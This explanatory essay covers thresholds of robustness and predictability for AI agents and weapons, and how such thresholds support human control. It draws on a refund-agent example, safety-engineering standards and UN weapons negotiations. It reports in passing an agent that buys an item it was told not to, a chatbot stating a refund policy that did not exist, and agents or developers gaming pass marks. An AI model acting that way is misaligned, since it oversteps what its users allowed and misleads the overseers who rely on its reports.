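# Robustness and predictability thresholds for AI systems as preconditions for human control

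## What robustness, predictability and human control mean

Human control over an AI system is people's practical ability to foresee, direct, stop and answer for what the system does. That ability depends heavily on the system's robustness and predictability. Robustness is how well the system keeps performing when its inputs, tools or surroundings differ from normal. Predictability is how well people, or the system itself, can tell in advance what it will do and when it will fail. Engineers, lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether rules should require a minimum level of each before a system may act without a person's approval.

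### A refund agent

Suppose an online shop lets an AI agent handle refunds. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* defines an agent as a system that independently accomplishes tasks on someone's behalf. This one checks each claim against the returns policy, then pays or declines it. It can pay up to $100 without approval, and larger claims go to a clerk. The permission to pay small refunds is the agent's authority, meaning the actions it may take without a person approving each one. A threshold is a stated minimum on a measured property that a system must meet before it receives a certain authority. For example, the shop might require the agent to decide at least 98 of every 100 test claims correctly before letting it pay small refunds on its own.

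An agent that scores 98% can still be unreliable. It might approve the kettle claim on Monday and refuse an identical one on Tuesday, which is a failure of consistency, the extent to which repeated runs of the same task give the same result. It might understand "my kettle arrived broken" but not "the kettle was in pieces when I opened the box", or pay twice because the payment service was slow to respond. Both are failures of robustness. It might also be poorly calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence doesn't match how often it is right, as when it reports 95% confidence in decisions that are right only 70% of the time.

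Reliability is the umbrella term for consistent, robust and predictable performance under stated conditions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use the word in much the same way but add safety, defined as a bound on how bad the failures are. Part of their evidence comes from a simulated customer-service desk where agents issue refunds and change bookings. Across all 15 models they tested, wrong charges and refunds were the most common breach of the desk's rules.

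Any such result applies to a particular setting. The agent's deployment conditions are the tasks, data, users, tools, adversaries (such as customers who lie) and supervision it meets in use. Within these, the shop declares an operating envelope, the set of conditions in which it intends the agent to work, such as orders from its own website, in English, less than 90 days old. (In automated driving, the term is operational design domain.) In January, people who never placed an order start contacting the shop to return presents. This is distribution shift, a difference between the data or situations a system met in training or testing and those it meets in use. If the shop also rewrites its returns policy, the old test is outside its validity window, the period or set of conditions for which people may still rely on the result. If the order database goes down in the middle of a claim, the agent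 needs a safe state, a tested condition to fall back to when it cannot continue. Here it would cancel the transaction and hand the claim to a clerk.

Human control includes answering for what a system does, and a tribunal has already ruled on a case about this. Fortune reported that Air Canada's chatbot told customers about a refund policy that did not exist. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. According to *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a law-journal article on the case, the tribunal held Air Canada responsible for all the information on its website, including the chatbot's. A company can therefore be liable for behaviour it did not foresee, which gives it a reason to want a predictable system but does not make the system predictable.

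### Who foresees what

Predictability can mean two things. The first is an operator's ability to foresee a system's behaviour. The shop's manager, for example, knows before the day starts that the agent handles broken kettles well and gets gift vouchers wrong. *Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues, 2022), a report for the Alan Turing Institute, uses this meaning when it defines predictability as the degree to which one can answer the question of what an AI system will do. The second is a system's ability to signal that it is likely to fail, as when the agent attaches low confidence to a voucher claim and passes it on. Rabanser and colleagues base their definition on this signal.

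Either ability can exist without the other. A manager may have learned from months of complaints that vouchers cause trouble, although the agent reports full confidence every time. Or the agent may flag its doubtful cases well while the manager can't predict which claims it will flag tomorrow. The difference matters when deciding how much authority to grant the agent, because the manager's knowledge is available when the shop writes its rules, whereas the agent can flag a claim only once it receives it. Even a well-calibrated agent may not identify its likely errors. An agent that reports 90% confidence on every claim and is right on 90% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't indicate which claims it will get wrong.

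Higher accuracy does not necessarily make an agent easier to control, either. Suppose an agent decides 950 of 1,000 claims correctly, and its 50 errors are scattered with nothing to mark them. A clerk has to check all 1,000 claims to catch the errors. A second agent decides only 700 correctly, but its 300 errors all fall on claims involving gift vouchers. This agent is easier to control, because the shop can send the voucher claims to the clerk and let the agent decide the other 700. As Rabanser and colleagues point out, an average success rate cannot distinguish an agent that fails on particular kinds of task from one that fails at random equally often.

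*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which sets out a research programme of the same name, compares six imaginary self-driving systems, each with an average performance of 62.5%. One does badly on winding roads and another in fog, so a passenger can check the map or the weather to know when not to use them. Two of the others show no pattern that a simple model of road and weather can capture. The paper also acknowledges that a model that always fails is fully predictable. A refund agent that refuses everybody would pass any test of predictability, so a rule based on predictability alone would be a bad one.

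Correct behaviour can also be surprising. A reseller might buy 400 shirts, fail to sell them, and return them one at a time within the permitted period. The agent pays every claim, as the policy requires, to the dismay of the shop's owner. Taddeo and colleagues count such formally correct but unwanted outcomes as part of what they call the predictability problem, because the people who deploy a system need to foresee what it will do, and they may be unable to even when its behaviour follows correctly from the rules.

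### Three forms of human control

People can control the refund agent by approving each action, supervising it with a veto, or setting limits in advance. Each form of control requires them to know something different.

A clerk who approves each refund needs to know about the claim, including the order, the photograph of the kettle and the policy. The clerk can manage without much general knowledge of the agent if there is time to judge each proposal on its merits. Without that time, the approval is not a real check. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), a briefing paper for diplomats by Roff and Moyes, starts from the premise that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without real awareness, has no substantive control. A clerk with four seconds per claim has little more control than that person.

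Under supervision with a veto, the agent makes payments while the clerk watches and can interrupt. The clerk has to know what normal operation looks like and where the agent tends to go wrong, and has to notice problems in time. For Roff and Moyes, "timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days, depending on the technology and the harm at stake. The clerk has hours if the shop can recall a card refund until the evening, but no time if the agent makes an instant bank transfer. Since nobody can read every exchange, the agent's own signal of doubt matters more than it does under case-by-case approval.

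When managers set limits in advance, they exercise their judgement before the agent starts. The manager may cap each refund at $100, admit only recent orders and allow 200 payments a day. To know what will happen within those limits, the manager must foresee what customers may send and how the agent will behave across all the cases the limits allow. Roff and Moyes stress that predictable outcomes depend on understanding or controlling the context as well as the machine. Some limits, though, require very little knowledge of the agent. With the caps on refund size and daily payments, the shop cannot lose more than $20,000 a day, however strangely the agent reasons, as long as the payment system enforces the caps and the agent cannot change them. The caps do not determine how many honest customers the agent will turn away.

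The same forms appear in the debate about weapons. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, lists them as denied autonomy (a person controls every critical event), supervised autonomy, and boxed autonomy (a person confines the system to an operational box). Businesses can combine these forms. OpenAI's guide recommends that agents pass high-risk decisions, such as large refunds, to a person, especially early in deployment, according to BABL AI's *OpenAI Releases Practical Guide to Building LLM Agents for Real-World Workflows*.

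### From weapons to refunds

The demand for "meaningful human control" comes from disarmament. According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), the campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase in a 2013 report on British weapons, and by 2014 it had become a central theme of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. In an early account of the idea, Roff and Moyes put predictable, reliable and transparent technology first among their elements of control, followed by accurate information for the user, timely human action and accountability. They wrote that the user must understand the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use. Article 36 has since argued that people who do not sufficiently understand a system lose predictability and, with it, control.

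Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, gave the phrase the theory it lacked. They took it from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's work on free will, which asks what kind of control makes a person morally responsible for an action. They argued that being "in the loop" is not enough, because a person can be present and still lack the information, options or capacity to influence what matters. They proposed two necessary conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its environment. The tracing condition requires that an outcome can always be traced back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) restates the tracing condition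 and explains that this person needs a proper moral and technical understanding of the system.

Robustness and predictability are close to these conditions but not the same. If the shop's reason for a refund is that the goods arrived broken, the agent's decisions should vary with whether the goods are broken, as the mercury in a thermometer varies with temperature, a comparison from Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues. An agent that refunds "smashed" goods but not "damaged" ones is tracking the customer's wording instead. But an agent that consistently refused the customers who seemed least likely to complain would be robust and predictable while tracking the wrong thing. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their own measures, since a consistent, robust and calibrated agent may pursue goals at odds with the user's.

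Tracing depends on the operator's foresight. Luitel (2026) describes a shopper who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it anyway. The retailer, the agent's provider and the payment service may all hold accurate records, yet nothing in them links the charge to the task. A better log would provide that link, but it would not ensure that a person understood what the agent was capable of doing, which the tracing condition also requires.

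Calvert traces the concept from defence into driving and surgery and finds that it still gives too little explicit guidance for practice. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues had earlier tried to provide such guidance by proposing four properties that designers can work on. The first is an explicit domain of use. They borrow the idea of an operational design domain from automated driving, where a human driver is responsible outside that domain. They add moral limits, so that the domain should cover what the system ought to do as well as what it can do. For example, the shop might keep every claim that mentions an injury away from the agent, even if the agent would decide such claims accurately.

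Taddeo and colleagues, writing about national security, argue that nobody can account for every source of error in a system that many people design, develop and deploy. They want governance to address teams of people and machines together. They call for standards and certification schemes that assess predictability, which suggests fixed requirements. But they also propose adapting the safety engineering principle of keeping risk as low as reasonably practicable, which leaves the acceptable level to a judgement about each use, with less tolerance as the impact of the decision rises.

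The Predictable AI programme offers the most exact definitions. It measures a system's unpredictability as the lowest expected error that any predictor of a given kind can achieve, within a given budget of data and computing, when forecasting whether the system's results will be good. The predictor may be a person, the system itself or a separate model. The programme's paper reports an experiment in which researchers trained a small separate model to forecast when versions of GPT-3, an early language model, would fail at reformatting data. By rejecting cases with an estimated chance of success below 1%, they avoided 46% of failures and lost 1.5% of correct answers.

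On this definition, a system's predictability depends on who is predicting and what time and information they have. A clerk with a minute to spare and an engineer with a year of logs will not predict its behaviour equally well, so a threshold would have to specify the predictor and their resources. The programme also defines a "validity envelope", the largest range of conditions in which expected performance stays above one set level and the error in forecasting it stays below another. A system that is not robust can be useful inside that range if people know its limits. The shop's declared operating envelope is sound only where it falls within the validity envelope.

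### The dispute

Holland Michel (2020) asked how much predictability is enough for military AI in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute. UNIDIR's *Mystery Machines*, which introduced the study, noted that it was unclear how anyone could measure or enforce such thresholds. There are now three competing answers. Supporters of explicit thresholds want rules to state how robust and predictable a system must be before it receives a given authority, with higher minimums for greater authority. Others would leave the standard to accountable people who judge each use in its context, because no fixed figure suits every task and setting. A third view is that certain limits should hold however reliable a system becomes.

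These positions differ on four questions. Can anyone measure robustness and predictability well enough to base a rule on the measurements? Do test results still hold in use, when the customers, tools and policy have changed? Can human supervision compensate for a system that falls short, or does supervision fail in the same cases as the system? And when conditions change, how should a system's authority shrink or grow, and who decides?

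## The case for explicit thresholds that rise with autonomy

Supporters of explicit thresholds argue that supervisors cannot control a system whose errors they cannot predict. A clerk who cannot foresee which claims the refund agent will get wrong cannot step in before the money leaves, but is still responsible for the mistakes. Someone therefore has to find out how the agent behaves before the shop lets it pay refunds. The shop also has to write down in advance what counts as good enough. Otherwise, a manager under pressure to launch can see a score of 91% and set the standard at 91%.

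Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, criticises the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework for deliberately setting no thresholds and no decision rule. The framework encourages organisations to document hazards, measurements and controls, but a hospital can follow all of it and still not know whether a system is safe enough to use on patients. Aviation regulators issue airworthiness certificates and financial regulators impose capital requirements, and Saparning proposes an equivalent for AI, a revocable certificate that permits one system to operate in one jurisdiction for one purpose. Saparning argues that this would also help insurers, who cannot price a system's risk until it is settled whether the system may run.

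### Errors that reach customers

The arithmetic behind the argument is short. Suppose the refund agent takes N actions a day and gets a share p of them wrong, and a reviewer catches a share c of the wrong ones before they take effect. The agent makes N × p errors, and a share 1 − c of those gets past the reviewer. The expected number of harmful errors per day is therefore

N × p × (1 − c)

If the agent takes 10,000 actions a day and fails on 1% of them, it makes 100 errors. A reviewer who catches 80% of those lets 20 reach customers. If the shop removes the reviewer, the agent's failure rate must fall to 0.2% to keep that number at 20. The reviewer therefore reduces errors as much as a fivefold cut in the agent's failure rate would. A reviewer who catches only 10% of errors adds little, since lowering the failure rate from 1% to 0.9% would have the same effect.

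Removing the reviewer often raises N as well, because the agent no longer has to wait for a person. If the shop then handles 50,000 claims a day, the failure rate has to fall to 0.04% to keep the total at 20.

Robustness and predictability affect different terms. When an agent lacks robustness, p rises as conditions change. If the January rush of unwanted presents pushes the failure rate from 1% to 3%, the same reviewer lets through 60 errors a day. Predictability mainly affects c, because a reviewer who knows where the errors cluster can catch more of them in the same hours. Treating c as fixed, as the relation does, is a simplification because a reviewer may become less attentive as errors become rarer.

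It also counts every error as equal. Rabanser and colleagues describe two file-management agents that are both 80% accurate. One occasionally misnames a folder, while the other has permanently deleted documents from a shared drive. To capture the difference, one can sort errors into classes, give each class its own failure rate, catch rate and cost, and add up the results:

expected harm = N × the sum, over all classes, of p × (1 − c) × cost

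Suppose the refund agent overpays by $20 in 1% of claims and emails a customer's bank details to a stranger in one claim per 100,000. Each leak costs the shop $50,000. If the reviewer catches 80% of both errors, overpayments cost an average of $400 a day and leaks cost $1,000, although leaks are a thousand times rarer. If the reviewer checks only the refund amounts, not the email recipients, leaks cost $5,000 a day.

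The shop can also run the calculation backwards to get a threshold for each kind of error, which a single pass mark for accuracy would not provide. If it will accept average losses of $100 a day from leaks, and the reviewer does catch 80% of them, the agent can leak details in at most one claim per million. Without the reviewer, the limit is one in five million.

### Requirements that rise with autonomy

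Based on their measurements, Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University recommend that reliability inform deployment decisions. An organisation could, for example, require minimum levels of consistency and safety before it moves an agent from an isolated pilot into real use, much as an aircraft must be certified before it enters service. They also recommend that the requirements rise with autonomy. Programmers review a coding assistant's suggestions before they take effect, and the team credits this review for the wide adoption of such assistants despite their imperfect reliability. In an unattended workflow, the agent's output is the final action. An agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may therefore be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system.

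Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, turn the same idea into a formal requirement. They define four levels of autonomy. At L0 the agent only makes suggestions, and at L1 it proposes a plan for a person to approve. At L2 it acts within set boundaries and passes a case to a person when its confidence falls below a threshold. At L3 it acts alone within its envelope and reports afterwards. Their "autonomy monotonicity" requirement is that an agent at a higher level must face more test scenarios, and pass a larger share of them, than an agent at a lower level. In symbols, if level i is higher than level j, then

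|S(i)| > |S(j)| and θ(i) > θ(j)

where |S| is the number of scenarios and θ is the pass mark. Tuan and Sanyal present this as a design axiom and say that it is not a theorem. They treat the number of scenarios and the pass mark as engineering choices for each level, so the requirement doesn't indicate how much higher the pass mark should go.

The error relation provides part of the missing reason. Moving from L0 to L3 reduces c to zero, so the tolerable failure rate falls if the workload and the stakes stay the same. The number of scenarios should then rise too, because demonstrating a lower failure rate takes more trials.

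But this reasoning only works when other things are equal. An agent that sorts the shop's product photographs on its own can be allowed more mistakes than one that only suggests drug doses to a nurse. Supervision also has to be real. If a reviewer approves everything at L0, c is zero, so the agent needs the same failure rate there as at L3, and a rule based only on the autonomy label would set the pass mark too low. The sounder version of the position sets thresholds by the agent's authority, the stakes and the supervision people actually provide.

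Tuan and Sanyal's implementation approves an agent that passes at least 95% of its scenarios, blocks one that passes fewer than 80%, and requires an authorised person's approval in between. Because some scenarios are deliberate attacks and boundary cases, these figures don't measure error rates in ordinary use. Their design also requires the scenarios to cover at least 95% of the applicable regulatory requirements. In their pilot, the best of four methods for generating scenarios covered 48.3% on average, so even a 95% pass rate on those scenarios would leave about half the requirements untested.

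### Where other fields get their numbers

Engineers in older industries have had to justify such figures for decades. Many of them use IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety equipment that dates from 1997. It grades safety functions, such as a system that shuts a valve when the pressure in a pipe climbs too high, into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function that has to act no more than about once a year, the level limits the average probability that it fails when someone or something calls on it. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) lists the bands:

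| Level | Average probability of failure per demand | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

For functions that act more often, the standard counts dangerous failures per hour instead. SIL 2 then means between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ per hour, according to Pepperl+Fuchs, a manufacturer of industrial equipment. The two scales roughly match at one demand a year. At that rate, a function that fails once in 100 demands fails once in 876,000 hours, which is close to 10⁻⁶ per hour. The units matter when borrowing these figures, because one failure in 100 demands, the upper limit of SIL 2 for a valve that acts once a year, would mean about four failures an hour for a refund agent that handles 10,000 claims a day.

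The required level depends on the gap between a plant's risk without the safety function and the risk people will tolerate. If a vessel would otherwise rupture once in 10 years, and the tolerable rate is once in 5,000 years, the function must reduce the risk by a factor of 500, which is SIL 2. In an example from the engineering company ABB, a loss of cooling water could rupture a distillation column and start a fire. Several existing protections in series bring the likelihood down to 10⁻⁷. Adding a safety function that fails on one demand in 100, a failure rate that corresponds to the reviewer's 1 − c, brings it down to 10⁻⁹.

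What counts as tolerable is a judgement. Part 5 of the standard, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), offers both quantitative and qualitative methods for choosing a level, and the choice depends on the industry and the circumstances. Ladkin (2008) reports that Britain's safety regulator uses the standard to assess whether a system has reduced risk "as low as reasonably practicable", as English law requires, so a numerical scheme can coexist with a legal judgement. Taddeo and colleagues wanted to adapt this legal principle for AI.

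Even for valves and pressure sensors, the calculated risk reduction depends on assumptions. In a worked example, the 61508 Association calculates that a pressure-protection system reduces risk by a factor of 777. A less optimistic assumption about faults that affect several redundant parts at once lowers the figure to 717. Also allowing for routine tests that miss some faults lowers it to 295. All three figures fall within SIL 2, which is a good argument for setting thresholds as wide bands.

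US aviation guidance sets stricter limits for more severe failures. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), from the Federal Aviation Administration, allows a failure that significantly reduces safety margins about once per 100,000 flight hours. For a failure that could seriously injure or kill a small number of people, the limit is about once per 10 million hours. For a catastrophic failure, normally one that destroys the aircraft, it is about once per billion hours (10⁻⁹ per flight hour).

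The last figure comes from historical accident rates and a round guess. In the 1960s, British regulators certifying Concorde estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. That gave a limit of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for all system causes combined. To avoid analysing every combination, the regulators later assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided the limit equally among them, which gave 10⁻⁹ for each.

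The FAA doesn't rely on the 10⁻⁹ threshold alone. No single failure may lead to a catastrophe, except in extremely implausible circumstances, and a calculated probability below 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The agency also considers it infeasible to put probabilities on crew errors, so the analysis assigns no measured value to c. Instead, it treats the pilots' correction as successful if they can recognise the warning and the required action doesn't overload them. Otherwise, the manufacturer has to change the task or the system.

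Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Courts already apply this standard of conduct to motorists. It is more demanding than the average driving record, which includes drunk and distracted drivers. But it contains no figure, and someone still has to decide which roads, injuries and distances to compare.

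A shop could likewise require its agent to make no more errors than a trained clerk. One difficulty is that a single mistake by an agent can affect far more claims. A clerk who misreads the returns policy mishandles only the claims they process, but an agent that misreads it the same way could mishandle all 10,000 claims.

### Gaming and hidden disasters

Developers may aim for a published pass mark and reach it without making the agent any better. They could train it on claims that resemble those in the test, or have it pass every difficult claim to a clerk so that it easily reaches 98% on the rest. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that developers can game their measures and create a false sense of security. They also warn that people who treat a good score as sufficient could use it to justify premature deployment. To make gaming harder, they recommend tests that generate new variations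 instead of reusing a fixed set. Saparning would refuse to calculate a score until the developer had supplied the required evidence, such as real logs and monitoring plans. Supporters of thresholds can add that discretion can also be abused, and that an outsider can at least check a result against a published figure.

Exceptions can also weaken a standard. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, report that the Space Shuttle had more than 3,000 waivers at any time and just over 4,000 critical components in total. Each waiver allowed the Shuttle to fly with a potential problem that engineers had not completely resolved. A threshold does not restrain an organisation that wants to launch if it can also grant the waivers.

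Averages can also conceal rare but serious failures. Tuan and Sanyal tested an agent that screened new customers of a Vietnamese bank for money laundering, running it alongside the real process. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list, because a faulty rule had stripped the accents from Vietnamese names. The bank is liable for such misses under Vietnamese law, but a simple pass rate would give each one the same weight as a misfiled form.

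The usual reply is to judge severe harm by a separate pass-or-fail condition instead of including it in the average. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm 1% of the time could still have a high average score. They treat any decline in safety as a breach of a hard constraint. Saparning goes further and requires every property to pass separately. Suppose a system scores 95 out of 100 on four properties and 40 on the fifth, people's ability to shut it down. Its average of 84 would clear a threshold of 80, but under Saparning's rule the 40 is enough to deny it permission. In safety-critical uses, the lower end of each score's margin of error must also clear the threshold, so a score of 82 give or take 5 would fail too.

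One such condition for the refund agent might be that it never discloses one customer's bank details to another. A single disclosure during testing would disqualify it, however accurate its refund decisions were. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because an agent that discloses nothing during testing could still do so later.

### Reliable parts and unsafe systems

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues more fundamentally that reliability cannot stand in for safety at all. Leveson (2011) concluded in *Engineering a Safer World* that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". In a column for Communications of the ACM, Leveson gives the example of a gun that is both reliable and safe when someone fires it in an empty desert, pointing it away from themselves. If the same person fires it in a crowded shopping mall, the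 gun is no longer safe, though its reliability has not changed.

The same thing can happen inside a system, because components that have not failed can still interact in unsafe ways, as Dulac and colleagues note. Suppose the refund agent resends a payment request whenever it gets no answer within 30 seconds, and the payment service treats each request as a new one. Both are working as their designers intended. But if the service's replies are delayed one afternoon, thousands of customers could be paid twice, and testing either part alone would not have revealed the problem. Leveson proposes treating safety as a control problem, with engineers identifying the dangerous states of the whole system and then designing constraints that keep it out of them.

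Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, explains why the engineering figures above don't transfer easily to AI. Hardware components fail at random, at rates that engineers can measure. Software failures are systematic, meaning a particular cause keeps producing them until someone changes the design. How often a fault shows up therefore depends on how often customers send the inputs that trigger it, so p depends on the customers as well as the agent. Khlaaf argues that properly assessing the risks of a general-purpose model requires first defining the conditions in which it will operate. A supporter of thresholds can accept this and include those conditions in the threshold.

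Some of Leveson's followers have taken the criticism too far. Sherwood (2018), in *Relationship of reliability and safety*, a message to an engineers' mailing list, cites the sentence about necessity and sufficiency to defend the claim that researchers have debunked any correlation between component reliability and system safety. Ladkin had rightly called that claim somewhat misleading. Smoking is neither necessary nor sufficient for lung cancer, but it is a very good predictor of it. Similarly, a minimum level of reliability can be worth requiring even if it doesn't guarantee safety.

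Leveson also criticizes the numbers themselves. After examining hundreds of accident reports over 40 years, Leveson found that virtually every accident involved a system whose probabilistic assessment had shown that the accident could not or would not happen. This is a serious warning against trusting a calculated 10⁻⁹, but we can't infer from it how often such assessments are wrong, because accident reports leave out the systems that never had an accident. The FAA, by contrast, says its values have stayed the same since Concorde because safety in service has been acceptable. But it credits the combination of numbers, fail-safe design and qualitative review, so we can't tell from the record what the numbers contributed.

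Supporters' best reply is to change what they measure. Instead of setting a threshold for the agent's accuracy, the shop could set one for dangerous outcomes of the whole arrangement, including the payment service and the clerks, such as double payments per million claims. That would catch the slow afternoon, but not a danger that nobody had thought to list. Leveson traces virtually all software-related accidents to unsafe requirements rather than to software that departed from its requirements. For example, the agent makes no errors on the reseller's 400 unsold shirts, so no threshold on p would protect the shop's owner.

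## The case for leaving the standard to judgement in context

An attentive manager might have noticed the reseller's 400 shirts and stopped the refunds. Supporters of judgement in context want to rely on people like that manager. They think the law should require adequate foresight and control, hold specific people responsible for both, and let those people decide what is adequate for the task. The idea is most developed for autonomous weapons, where governments have argued about its wording for more than a decade.

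### Why a single number might not work

American diplomats argue that no single threshold can suit every system, mission and threat, according to *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an analysis from the Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy. Its example is a defensive system that shoots down drones in a high-threat area, which may need less human input in the moment than a loitering munition (an armed drone that circles until it finds a target) used over a city.

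Simple arithmetic supports the point. Suppose a weapon mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a military one. If it encounters V civilian vehicles on a mission, the expected number of wrongful attacks is

V ÷ 1,000

On a desert road with 20 civilian vehicles, a weapon that mistakes one in 1,000 civilian vehicles for a target would make, on average, one wrongful attack in 50 missions. In a suburb with 5,000 civilian vehicles, it would average five on every mission. A rule that only required an error rate of one in 1,000 would allow both uses. The calculation also understates the danger in the suburb, because it assumes that the weapon recognises vehicles as well in a crowded street as on an empty road.

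A supporter of thresholds can reply that the rule should limit wrongful attacks per mission instead. With a limit of 0.02, the weapon could still patrol the desert road, but it would need an error rate of one in 250,000 to enter the suburb.

Even that limit fits awkwardly with the law of war (international humanitarian law). This law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to take precautions, and it forbids attacks in which the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The harm it permits depends on the target. A small risk to a passing car might be lawful if the target is a missile launcher about to fire on a town, but unlawful if the target is an empty lorry. American diplomats argue that the law already requires human judgement on these questions and that new standards of control are therefore unnecessary.

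Khlaaf's point that software failures depend on the inputs matters even more in war, because enemies adapt and choose some of the inputs. A weapon that misreads one camouflage pattern in 1,000 during testing has a failure rate of 0.1%, but it would fail far more often once the enemy found that pattern and painted it on every truck.

Publishing a limit could make it easier for an opponent to stop a weapon from firing. If a rule allowed the weapon to fire only when its camera could see for 500 metres, the opponent would know to make smoke. But a government could keep the limit secret and still hold its weapons to it. American diplomats also object that fixed standards would hold back their forces against opponents who face no such limits, but that is true of any demanding rule, whether or not it contains a number.

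### The UN expert group's text

The main international forum for this debate is a Group of Governmental Experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 parties. The group works by consensus, so a few determined states can keep a sentence out. Its draft of December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks. (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems.)

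The draft prohibits the use of such weapons if their effects in an attack cannot be "anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires in the circumstances. Anticipating effects requires predictability and limiting them requires control, but the draft sets no figure for either. Because the test depends on the circumstances of use, a weapon that passes it on the desert road could fail it in the suburb.

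The draft also lists ways for states to keep the effects foreseeable, such as restricting the types of target, the duration, the geographical area and the number of engagements a weapon can carry out on its own. In the example above, restricting the area or duration reduces V. If vehicles are spread evenly, a commander who confines the weapon to a hundredth of the suburb cuts the expected number of wrongful attacks from five to 0.05. A cap on engagements helps even if the estimated error rate is wrong, because a weapon that can attack only twice can make at most two wrongful attacks. The refund agent's caps on payments limit the shop's losses in the same way. But someone still has to choose the size of the area and the number of attacks for each operation, because the draft doesn't set them.

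Other measures keep the weapon within what the commander foresaw. States should ensure that it cannot significantly change its mission parameters, including through machine learning during use, without human intervention. They should also ensure that people can deactivate it in time, or that it can disable or destroy itself.

The Group of Governmental Experts repeatedly added and deleted the words "predictable" and "reliable", as the table shows. Human Rights Watch objected in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) that the December draft had dropped an earlier requirement for adequate predictability and reliability. The July 2026 draft restored such a requirement, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026).

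| Version | Wording on predictability and reliability |
|---|---|
| Earlier rolling text | Effects "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" |
| December 2025 | None of the four words; effects "adequately anticipated and controlled" |
| July 2026 | Identification, selection and engagement functions adequately predictable and reliable |
| Chair's suggestions, August 2026 | No "adequately"; effects as well as operation to be predictable |
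| Revised draft, 3 September 2026 | Predictable, reliable and traceable, with weaker wording on explainability |
| Final report, 4 September 2026 | None of the four words |

The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) provides an automatic transcript of the delegates' 2 September debate on the wording. Pakistan's delegate defended the four terms in detail. People must judge beforehand whether a weapon's effects will be lawful, the delegate argued, and can do so only if they can anticipate its behaviour (predictability). Their judgement is meaningful only if the weapon then consistently behaves as anticipated (reliability). Traceability and explainability allow investigators to establish afterwards what happened and who was responsible.

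Russia's delegate objected that the concepts were unclear and that nobody knew how they would apply in practice. The American delegate criticised the ban itself, calling the "anticipated and limited" paragraph unclear and duplicative. The United States could work with the two concepts but did not want a new prohibition where existing ones applied.

The Chair had removed "adequately" because some delegations found it ambiguous. That afternoon, the United Nations transcript shows, Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom asked for "adequately" or "sufficiently" to go back in. The unqualified text would have required weapons to be predictable without indicating how predictable, and a qualifier would have left that level to judgement. None of the three countries gave a figure for it. The British delegate added that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" are widely used technical terms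 but have no distinct legal meaning.

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, at a meeting that ran into the early hours of the next day. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the group removed the four terms and references to design and development and to ethical considerations, and narrowed the scope from all international law to humanitarian law. The organisation blames certain states, including Russia and the United States. It campaigns for a treaty, so it has reason to stress the losses, but Austria, which joined the consensus, also complained of important deletions and last-minute changes.

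The Chair gave a more favourable account in a later meeting, according to a transcript from the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The Chair said that the report requires control and human judgement to ensure that these weapons are used lawfully, and that it includes measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life. These measures are based on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances.

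By Pakistan's reasoning, people still need a predictable weapon to meet that requirement. The deletions may have more effect on who has to ensure that the weapon is predictable. The July wording asked states to ensure that a weapon's functions were predictable and reliable before anyone used it. Without it, more depends on the commander, who may have no means of testing the software. The United Nations transcript of 3 September shows that the Chair had also deleted a paragraph against manufacturing or transferring weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. Some states would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and "should" risked weakening existing obligations.

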